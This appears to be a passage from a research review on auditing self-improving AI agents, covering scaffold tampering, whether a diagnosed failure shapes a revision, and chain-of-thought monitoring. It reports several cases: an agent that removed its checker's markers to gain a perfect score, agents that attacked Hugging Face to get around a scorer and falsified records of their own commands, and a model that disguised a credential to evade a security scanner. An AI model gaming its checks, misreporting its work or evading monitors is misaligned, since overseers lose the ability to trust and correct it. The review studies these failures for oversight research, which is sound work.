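All of these methods assume that the log records what happened. That assumption can be false if an agent can edit its own logging code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear example.

In a side experiment, the developers changed the system's goal from solving coding tasks to finding a revision that would stop the agent from inventing tool use. When its input grew very long, the Claude model inside the agent sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed.

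To detect when the model imitated tool calls instead of making them, the developers had the agent's code write special markers whenever it used a tool. A separate checker then searched the model's own text for those markers. Any it found there meant that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task, one for not imitating any tool calls and, if it earned that, another for using tools in every model call. The developers hid the checker's code from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

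Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two revisions in its lineage, but it did so by removing the markers the checker looked for in the log, without fixing the underlying problem. Version 96 made a real attempt to fix it by detecting invented tool calls and deleting them from the output, but scored 1.67, so choosing by score would have meant picking the wrong version.

Readers can tell from the diff what happened only if they know how the checker works. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. The agent couldn't see the checker, so it may even have made the change for that reason, and the scoring then rewarded it. The developers noticed that such exploits were more common when they left the checker visible. People could reconstruct the case because the loop had stored every version of the code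 in an archive the agent didn't control.

### An audit of scaffold edits

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looks for such edits systematically. It defines harness tampering as a change to the scaffold that makes a version seem better than it is, or that breaks a rule about access, sources or completeness. In the paper's example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. The definition does not depend on what the model intended or whether the change helped it.

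They classify each case by the job that the affected code does and by the obligation that it breaks. They distinguish five jobs, or functional roles:

- execution, which sets up and runs a version;
- evaluation, which turns its outputs into scores or judgments;
- selection, which accepts, rejects or promotes versions;
- recording, which writes down versions, results and decisions;
- propagation, which passes code, records or memory to later iterations.

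The seven obligations are easier to grasp with examples. Those in the table are invented, apart from the overwritten accuracy.

| Obligation | What has to hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion that people base on it | Counting a task as solved because the program didn't crash |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for | Saving the accuracy as 1.0 whatever the tests found |
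| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its prescribed procedure | Repeating a test until it passes when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within the permitted limits | Reading the hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and values stay intact | Editing a test that guards against cheating |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right version, run and source | Filing the parent's results under the child's name |
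| Required-set completeness | Nothing necessary is missing when someone makes a judgment | Leaving crashed tasks out of the average |

Real code changes come without labels that say which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues planted tampering themselves. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair sit at the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor can't succeed just by recognising its style. The test set contains 1,765 examples for classification, in which the auditor judges lines pointed out to it, and 1,801 for localization, in which it must find the tampering itself. People checked the quality of a subset.

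Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% of the indicated edits correctly, and three GPT 5.6 models reached 88% to 90%. They did much worse at identifying the kind of tampering, with best scores of 50.1% for the role and 52.3% for the obligation, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Tampering edits that the auditor missed counted as wrong on both, which lowers these scores somewhat. The categories also overlap. For example, removing the tool markers clearly belongs to recording, but it arguably either damaged a protected part of the log or left the log incomplete.

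Finding the tampering in a long diff is harder still. GPT 5.6 Sol located 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless counterparts. GPT 5.6 Luna located 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about a thirtieth of the cost. A small model that Wang and colleagues trained for the task located 83.4% but flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it would be useless without a second check.

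They then had Luna audit the published runs of five systems, one iteration at a time. The five were the three already named, ADAS, which searches for new agent designs in code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne doesn't evolve its own scaffold, but its agents modify the files and settings they work with.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent's lineage (average) | Most common role |
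|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage can't be rebuilt | Execution |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation |

For the lineage column, Wang and colleagues followed the best agent's parent links and counted the findings still active in that agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, findings from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Some final AFlow agents had none, though no AFlow run lasted longer than 20 iterations.

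Not all of these findings are attempts to cheat. In Hyperagents, 59% concern evaluation, even though the meta agent could not edit the official evaluator. These evaluation findings presumably involve checks and scoring code in the agent's own codebase, so they don't imply that the published benchmark results are false. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents. The rate of findings can still be high, because an edit that carelessly drops failed cases from a log breaks an obligation without malice.

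### How far to trust the rates

The percentages in the table are the shares of iterations that Luna flagged, and Luna makes mistakes in both directions. Its error rates come from single planted edits, while an iteration may contain dozens of edits, any of which can trigger a false alarm. If a change contains m harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

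1 − (1 − 0.063)^m.

This gives 18% for three edits, 48% for ten and 62% for fifteen. Under these assumptions, a system that never tampered but made fifteen harmless edits per iteration would score about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and one that made three would match AFlow. The calculation probably overstates the problem, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and most real edits are easier to recognise as harmless. Still, part of the difference between systems could come from the size of their changes.

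Misses lower the published share. Luna overlooks about a quarter of the planted tampering, so an iteration with a single tampering edit has about a one-in-four chance of looking clean. If there were no false alarms and every affected iteration contained exactly one such edit, the true share would be the published one divided by 0.749, which gives 84% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 98% for Hyperagents. For ADAS it gives 113%, which is impossible, so at least one of the two assumptions is false there. Real tampering may also be harder or easier to spot than the planted kind, and no formula can correct for that.

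Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but the published rates are Luna's own, uncorrected for its errors. Checking findings can only expose false alarms. To estimate misses, people would have to label a random sample of iterations that includes those where Luna flagged nothing. Without those labels, the audit supports the claim that edits of this kind probably occur in several systems, but it doesn't show how common they are.

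The counts for the final agents have the same weakness, because a harmless line that Luna flags in iteration 5 stays on the list as long as it stays in the code. A longer lineage also gives Luna more edits to flag. But the parent links don't depend on Luna's judgment. Once a person confirms that an edit is tampering, they can use the links to find the version that introduced it and every descendant that may have inherited it.

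## Whether the diagnosed failure shapes the change

Early in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, o1 diagnosed three different failures, in two software projects and for two different parents. Each time, it proposed letting the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Since all three failures led to the same proposal, the particular failure may have made little difference. Someone who read the log of only one case would see a failed task, a diagnosis and an edit, in that order, and would naturally conclude that the failure led to the new tool.

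Some developers acknowledge this gap. *EnactOpt* (2026), which describes a system that revises the scaffolds of agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, calls its diagnoses "revision hypotheses, not causal proofs". *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) criticises methods that revise an agent's written skills for inferring from a failure that an instruction is to blame, without checking whether the agent followed it. Such a method may then rewrite correct guidance, or repeat guidance that the agent will ignore again.

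The most direct test of whether the diagnosed failure shapes the edit is He's reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, together with two controlled studies.

### Three measures of a revision

A child repairs a task if its parent failed the task and the child solves it. For a revision prompted by a failure e, He calculates three quantities:

d = (1 if the child repairs e, otherwise 0) − (share of the parent's other failures that the child repairs)

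c = (share of the other failures in e's category that the child repairs) − (share of the failures outside that category that it repairs)

Δ = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / N

N is the number of tasks in the evaluation set. Directedness is the average of d over many revisions, category-level spread is the average of c, and net score change is the average of Δ.

Suppose a parent fails ten of 50 tasks. The editor sees one of these failures, the target, and the child repairs the target and two of the other nine. Then d = 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. If the target is one of four failures on Rust tasks, and both other repairs are also on Rust tasks, then c = 2/3 − 0/6, or 0.67. If the child also fails five of the 40 tasks the parent solved, Δ = (3 − 5)/50, a loss of four percentage points. The revision is well aimed at the target failure but makes the agent worse overall. The evaluator uses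 only scores, so it would record only the loss.

### Why the target has to be random

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks each target at random from the failed tasks, so a high repair rate for targets can't come from choosing tasks that looked easy to fix. When a child repairs three of its parent's ten failures, the chance that the target is among the three is q = 3/10 if seeing the target had no effect on the child. Summing q over all revisions gives the number of target repairs to expect without any directedness, with no assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used a related idea in 1943 to ask whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

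He measures the evidence with an e-value, which works like the winnings in a fair game. Before each revision, a gambler stakes a fraction λ of their capital on the target being repaired. The result multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(y − q),

where y is 1 if the child repairs the target and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, with λ = 1, the capital grows by a factor of 1.7 with probability 0.3 and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with probability 0.7. The expected factor is exactly 1, so without directedness the gambler can't expect a profit. The chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20 is then at most one in 20, which is why an e-value of 20 corresponds to the usual 5% level of significance. He averages the capital over 20 values of λ. In an archive, earlier results influence which parents and failures come up later, which can upset standard tests, but the e-value remains valid.

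### The result on the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs

A revision qualifies for the test if the loop chose a failed task as its target, the child worked, and the evaluator tested the child on that task. The six public runs contain 145 qualifying revisions. Their children repaired 12 targets, fewer than the 16.4 expected without directedness. The repair rate was 8.3% for targets and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The e-value was 0.15, so a gambler betting on directedness would have lost most of the capital. In the main SWE-bench run, the children repaired none of their 23 targets.

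A diagnosis could also help with similar problems without fixing the target, for example by improving how the agent runs Rust tests. He therefore checked whether the agent improved on other tasks in the target's programming language (for Polyglot) or project (for SWE-bench), and found no more improvement than chance would produce.

The test could have missed a small effect. A conventional version of it would have detected an effect 96% of the time if showing a failure raised its chance of repair by ten points, and 72% of the time if the rise was six points. The logs are therefore good evidence against a large directed effect in this system, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

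The results for the goals that the designers wrote by hand show that changes can look more directed in a log than they were. Every working child that was given the goal of fixing empty patches and tested on at least 50 tasks had fewer empty patches than its parent. Likewise, every such child given the context-length goal had fewer context overflows. But these comparisons leave out failed attempts. Only 18% of attempts with the context-length goal produced a working child that was tested on at least 50 tasks, compared with 40% for other choices. Across all attempts, the empty-patch and context-length goals raised the chance of the intended improvement by an estimated 10 and 3 percentage points, respectively, and neither estimate is statistically significant.

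### Selection as a rival explanation

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores still rose, although the average edit contributed little. In the main run, a typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average score change was +1.1 points, but the effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A loop that keeps many variants and builds more often on the good ones can use that variation even if the average edit achieves nothing.

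To check whether this could be enough, He simulated the run 2,000 times with edits whose true effect was zero on average. The simulation used the real system's rules for picking parents, its rate of broken children, and estimates of its test noise and of how much the effects of its edits varied. The median best score was 51% in the simulations, compared with 50% in the real run. It was 44%, compared with 39%, for the variant in which the starting agent does all the editing, and 24%, compared with 23%, for the variant without an archive.

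The agreement is weaker evidence because He took the simulation's settings from the same runs. It shows that selection among undirected edits could have produced the rise, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. The variant without an archive is a more direct check. It keeps every working child, so its final score is the starting score plus the sum of all the edits' effects and some test noise. The variant's score never exceeded 23.3%. Under He's assumptions about noise, that result would be hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per edit.

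Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at modifying itself. He finds no sign that better agents make edits that raise the score more. But on SWE-bench, 49% of self-editing agents' attempts produced a working child agent, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the rates were 75% and 23%. The benefit of self-editing may therefore come from having more working agents to select from.

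If the agent improved mainly through selection, o1's diagnoses explain why it proposed each change but not much about why the final agent is good. Someone investigating the agent's new ability would learn more from the evaluator, the rule for picking parents, and the record of variants that died out. They would also have to check how much of the ability is real. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that every automated search method it tested picked agent scaffolds that did worse than a simple majority vote, because test scores in such searches vary a lot by chance. A variant can therefore enter a lineage because of a lucky score as easily as because of a good edit.

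### Improving prompts with wrong answers

Earlier work on prompts had already cast doubt on the idea that improvement comes from accurate feedback. In one family of methods, a model answers practice questions, a model checks the answers against an answer key and writes feedback, and a model uses that feedback to rewrite the prompt. Developers call the feedback a "textual gradient", after the numerical gradients that determine how training changes a network's weights. If the analogy held, errors in the answer key should make the prompt worse.

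Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They falsified the answer key on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. The resulting prompts did not score significantly worse than prompts developed with the true answers on any of the three. With 30 runs per condition, the test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could have missed smaller ones. Removing the answers altogether did lower scores on the logic puzzles. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the process mostly adds general advice about the answer format or about reasoning longer, and rarely adds a lesson from a particular question.

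Melcer and colleagues also traced one very successful prompt to its source. In the logic puzzles, the model must work out which characters tell the truth, and the right answer is occasionally "unknown". The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in one puzzle. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly insisted that all three had definite answers. The next step generalised this into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the prompt came to forbid giving up. The model's "unknown" answers are usually wrong, so the false rule raised the score. When the prompt's eight sections were tested separately, the one containing this rule was the one that affected accuracy.

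In this case the diagnosed failure did shape the change, and a person can follow every step, but the diagnosis was false. When the true answer key replaced the critic, the prompts usually gained softer, more accurate advice, which the model often didn't follow. Selecting by score would therefore favour the false diagnosis over the true one.

### When the failure does matter

In He's first controlled study, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions using short written instructions. The same model then revised the instructions after seeing one randomly chosen question it had answered wrongly, along with the correct answer. Of 27 revisions to the original instructions, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The test can therefore detect when revisions target the failure shown.

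Those revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. Many of them had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers, and the model then ran out of space or answered in a form that the scoring program rejected. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss. When the instructions contained deliberately planted bad rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, revisions corrected the answers to 61% of the questions shown and 24% of the other failed questions. The benefit spread to other questions of the same category, and the score rose by 5.4 points.

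The diagnoses in this study also support the criticism in *Evolve Where It Matters*. One planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scoring program expected "5". In six of 12 such cases, the diagnosis incorrectly stated that the model had broken the rule. None of the 12 revisions undid the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly.

The second study keeps the target failure fixed and varies what the editor sees: the target itself, another failure of the same kind, or a failure of a different kind. Before collecting the data, He wrote down the hypotheses. The study covers Qwen3-4B, the similar-sized Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing programs with a small library of helper functions. In some conditions the editor could rewrite everything, and in others only the part He judged relevant to the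 target. Each table cell gives the share of targets repaired, then the score change in points on held-out questions, which no editor had seen.

| What the editor saw | What it could change | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Everything | 60%, +1.3 | 28%, +2.1 | 15%, +4.4 |
| A failure of the same kind | Everything | 47%, +1.4 | 18%, +1.2 | 18%, +4.9 |
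| A failure of another kind | Everything | 26%, +1.0 | 26%, +2.2 | 6%, +5.1 |
| The target | One part | 69%, +1.8 | 35%, −0.4 | 56%, +11.2 |
| A failure of the same kind | One part | 41%, +1.6 | 32%, +0.6 | 54%, +11.1 |
| A failure of another kind | One part | 31%, +1.9 | 29%, +2.1 | 17%, +6.6 |

Showing the editor the target failure instead of a similar one raised Qwen3-4B's repair rate by 20 points (confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). Phi-4-mini's rate rose by about 7 points, which was not significant. But Qwen's score on held-out questions hardly depended on which failure the editor was shown. The tool-using agent gained most when the editor was pointed to the faulty helper function, information that a real editor wouldn't have. For this agent, a similar failure worked as well as the target because failures of the same kind shared a cause.

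Across both instruction-following models and the tool-using agent, held-out scores improved mainly when the failures had an identifiable cause that an edit could remove. The tool-using agent kept comparing dollars with cents even without planted bugs, and edits based on the right failure and location raised its score by 9.8 points. No method improved average held-out accuracy on the reasoning questions with the original instructions, which contained no planted error.

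Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, using larger models and nearly 0.9 million runs. They labelled each failure by type before looking at which fix worked. For execution errors, a scaffold that reports errors and allows retries did 9.6 points better than the average of the other fixes. For procedural errors, adding a written skill had no significant advantage. On a reading test with the smallest model, the richer scaffold fixed 77% of the failures that had left an error signal and 1% of those that hadn't. Nearly all of those fixes corrected the answer's format, so a fix that fits the diagnosis may still be shallow.

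### Newer evidence that failures carry information

Most of the models in He's analysis are small or old. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and varied whether the model revising a skill saw successful attempts, failed attempts or both. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a revised skill did better than the original on validation tasks, and all 11 of these skills came from revisions that used failed attempts. On a spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with the original skill, 85.8% after revisions based only on failures, and 47.7% after revisions based only on successes.

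This is good evidence that failures as a group contain useful information. The study compares whole sets of feedback, so it doesn't show whether a revision repairs the failures that prompted it more often than it repairs other failures. Selection also remains important, since only 55 of 388 candidate skills set a new best score. Liu and colleagues describe the process as a search filtered by validation.

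*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta et al., 2026) tested the content of failure records inside a loop modelled on Hyperagents. The records describe earlier revisions that lowered the score, so that later agents can avoid them. With the records shuffled but their length unchanged, accuracy on Polyglot fell from 45% to 38%. Without any shared records, it was 28%. This suggests that accurate records help, but each condition had only five runs. The full system also learned to switch to a different model partway through, which may account for some of the seven-point gap.

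The source of the feedback matters as well. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), an agent that judged its own failures scored lower on both benchmarks than an agent that didn't revise itself. Feedback from real test results and error messages helped. More detailed feedback raised the score from 29.9 to 34.0 on one benchmark but made almost no difference on the other.

### What a directedness test can miss

A revision that repairs every failure equally has no directedness, however useful it is. If a broken file editor caused all ten failures in the earlier example and the child repaired all ten, then d = 1 − 9/9 = 0. Directedness also disappears if most failures have causes that a scaffold edit can't fix, such as a gap in the model's knowledge.

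A simple model in He's preprint covers both situations. Suppose that a share u of the failures have causes that an edit can reach, and that there are K such causes, all equally common. Seeing a failure with a reachable cause, the editor fixes that cause with probability a, and otherwise fixes one of the K at random. Fixing a cause repairs each failure that it produced with probability s. If edits have no other effects, the model's formula reduces to

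directedness = a × s × u × (1 − 1/K).

In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures had a visible scaffold problem, such as an empty patch. Suppose only these failures were reachable and they had two causes. An editor with a = 0.5 and s = 0.4 would then have a directedness of 1.7 points, which is within the confidence interval for the logs. The logs are therefore consistent with an editor that often diagnoses failures correctly but can rarely fix them.

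A strong link to one task is also less likely because o1's instructions ask for general improvements. He replies that an edit removing the cause of a failure should still fix that failure more often than others, unless they all share the cause. Even so, the designers may have wanted a general improvement prompted by a specific failure. An edit closely tied to one failure can be worse, because it may generalise badly. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts after reflecting on failures, turned a five-line prompt into one of 195 lines. The added text consisted of named lessons for individual tasks, and lessons from the first set of tasks appear to have hurt performance on the next.

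Newer agents may be harder to test this way, because the method depends on drawing failures at random and the meta agent in Hyperagents chooses which earlier results to consult. If it prefers failures that it can fix, their repair rate will be high whether or not their details shaped the edit. Developers could make the test work again by randomly assigning some of the failures that the agent must examine and recording the child's results on all of the parent's failures. For now, logs from an agent that picks its own evidence record its reasons more fully than the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs do, but they are less useful for checking whether those reasons affected the edit.

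## Reading the agent's written reasoning

A coding agent asked to speed up a program might write in its chain of thought that time is short and that the tests use only three inputs, so it will store the three correct answers instead of computing them. It then does so. If someone reruns the task many times without a deadline and the agent stores the answers just as often, the deadline made no difference and the agent's stated reason was wrong. Anyone who read the chain of thought would still have expected the agent to cheat.

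The text in this example has poor faithfulness because the stated reason doesn't match what produced the decision. Its monitorability is good because a reader can use it to predict a property of the agent's behaviour, in this case cheating. Monitorable reasoning is often enough for an overseer who only wants to stop bad revisions, but one who wants to know why the agent chose a revision needs faithful reasoning.

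*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish the other. In one of its experiments, open models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, an automated monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning text helped. A fair test of monitorability therefore needs a comparison monitor that can't see the reasoning. The text's faithfulness also remained open, because seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause of the changed answers.

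### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into the open

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the main argument for expecting the text to be informative. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers, with information moving only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs too many successive steps for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in, using the chain of thought as working memory. Models also learn from human writing, so by default people can understand what they write. If the most harmful behaviour requires long planning, that planning should leave a readable trace.

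Each step of this argument has weak points, and Korbak and colleagues raise several of them. The architecture forces some reasoning through the text, but other relevant reasoning can stay in the activations, so harmless-looking text may accompany a harmful plan. A model could also, in principle, use ordinary words with private meanings. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work. New architectures that reason in activations, or monitoring that puts pressure on the text during training, could weaken the effect, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists both as threats.

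Models also write out reasoning that they don't strictly need. This habit has helped people catch agents that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a reward. It offers less protection than a need to reason in writing, because a model that learned someone was reading could drop it.

For self-improving agents, the argument applies better to the whole task than to each decision within it. Diagnosing a failed run may take thousands of words of reasoning, while choosing to add a tool instead of editing a prompt may take hardly any, particularly if the model tends to add tools anyway. So the model can need its chain of thought for the diagnosis and still not write down what led it to add a tool.

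### Influences missing from the text

In a well-known series of tests up to 2025, researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned the hints in their reasoning. Defenders of monitoring replied that the models didn't need to reason about these questions, so they could choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. In two earlier experiments where the models demonstrably needed their reasoning, it was perfectly or almost perfectly monitorable.

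Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, put this defence to the test. They gave models difficult problems with many possible answers, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from symptoms, laboratory values and patient characteristics. They then varied whether the prompt contained a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex. Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute in the prompt and p₀ the rate without it. Among the correct answers given with the attribute, the share that it influenced is at least

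R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, then R is 20%, so the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. Bürger and colleagues' monitorability score divides the share of correct answers whose reasoning mentions the influence by R, with a maximum of 1. If only 1% of the correct answers mention it, the score is 0.05. They also computed the score using only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, to rule out after-the-fact justifications.

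On the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The experiments covered four open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families.

How serious this is depends on what one expects of an explanation. The score counts any attribute with a sizeable effect as a key factor that the text should mention, but a doctor who weighs a patient's sex along with a dozen other signs might not mention it either. The method also gives only rates, so it can't show whether the attribute mattered in a particular diagnosis. The percentages come from single, harmless questions, so they don't directly apply to frontier agents that work for days.

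Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the property that the monitor is looking for. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a consistent result from the benchmark MonitorBench, where monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning. If Bürger and colleagues are right, an agent that plans at length how to hide a change from its evaluator will probably write about it, unless it has learned to conceal such plans. But an agent with a slight preference for short patches may never mention length, even though that preference could shape a lineage over dozens of revisions.

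### What people learn from whole runs

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studies 120 runs of three agents that repair software. It splits the runs into 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and a result, and labels about 14,000 relationships between these parts. One label marks an action that doesn't fit the thought before it, and another marks a thought that misreads a result, such as "The bug was fixed" after a failed test.

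Mismatches between agents' thoughts and actions were rare but strongly associated with failure or higher cost. In failing runs, agents also tended to repeat an action without following it up, or to produce one fix after another without testing in between. A self-improvement loop could use these patterns to diagnose failures better than it could from a score alone.

The labels compare only parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps. If an agent misreads a log in step 4 and therefore chooses the wrong repair in step 30, no label connects the two errors. A good match between thought and action also isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the opening example, storing the three answers follows from the agent's thought, but the stated reason is false. Resampling the sentences of a chain of thought can test more directly which of them affect a decision.

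### Reconstructing motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to establish why they joined. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

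The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could compare what an agent told the others with what it was reasoning at the time by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, rate the passages it found from 1 to 5 and write summaries. The investigators read selected passages.

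To study the agents' motives, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had the model tag every reason each agent expressed. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the program that would score them or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30, though METR says these two motives were often hard to separate.

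The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes within hours of setting up their message board, so they didn't need to steal them. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They were apparently trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't set up. Without their reasoning and messages, an investigator would probably have concluded that they were trying to get the answers.

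The reasoning would also have been a useful warning. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

Faithfulness is harder to judge. The tags count the motives that agents expressed, and METR didn't have time to check them in detail. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators couldn't, for example, rerun an agent without its peers' requests to see whether it would still have joined. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including such causes, could take weeks or months.

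OpenAI's selection of transcripts also affected what the investigators could see. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of intrusion and contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR needed a much larger set to discover that agents had falsified some records of their own commands, which it found in at least 96 transcripts. The cases it saw were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, for reasons METR doesn't know, so where command records were falsified, the reasoning may be better evidence than the record of actions.

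METR estimates that its data cover only a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning and had METR paraphrase the others, so outside readers can't check the motives for themselves.

### Following a sequence of actions

Designers of a monitor that works while the agent is running have to choose how much of the run it considers at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential to avoid detection. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.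 The model stated that it was trying to get past the scanner, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because its models had tended to forget them.

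OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers or false-alarm rate. The comparison is less exact because the model didn't always try the same thing again in the replays. The severity ratings are also debatable, since one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

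A self-improving agent could spread a harmful change over several versions. For example, version 12 might shorten the error messages, version 15 might move them to a different file, and version 19 might stop reading that file. A monitor that keeps no memory between sessions would classify each edit as routine maintenance. To detect the harmful change, it would need the agent's earlier revisions and the reasoning behind them, as well as the current run.

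### Asking the agent

People can also ask the agent to explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over a multi-turn conversation. The model builds a picture of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to fit. The person also builds a better picture of the model. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a model trained on a project's entire history of code changes, experiments and discussions, which developers could question about patterns they had missed.

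Such a partner would be useful for reviewing a lineage of 80 agents, where the main difficulty is often knowing what to ask. A reviewer who asks about a new file editor might learn that three earlier versions had tried something similar and that two had failed for the same reason. The reviewer could then check this in the logs.

One objection is that the system being studied also produces the explanation, so it could leave out anything it has a reason to hide. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour of deceptive models, and that direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. They reply that a long conversation makes deception harder, because the model has to keep its story consistent. Researchers could also alter the model's internals during the conversation and compare its explanations with the effects. But no experiments are offered to support these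 proposals. A model can also give the same wrong explanation consistently without intending to deceive.

Even an honest agent may lack the information to explain its earlier changes. The language model usually has no record of earlier runs except what the scaffold gives it. When someone asks version 8 of an agent why it has a certain tool, the model infers a plausible reason from the available notes, much as an outsider would. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent never saw the failures that prompted its edits.

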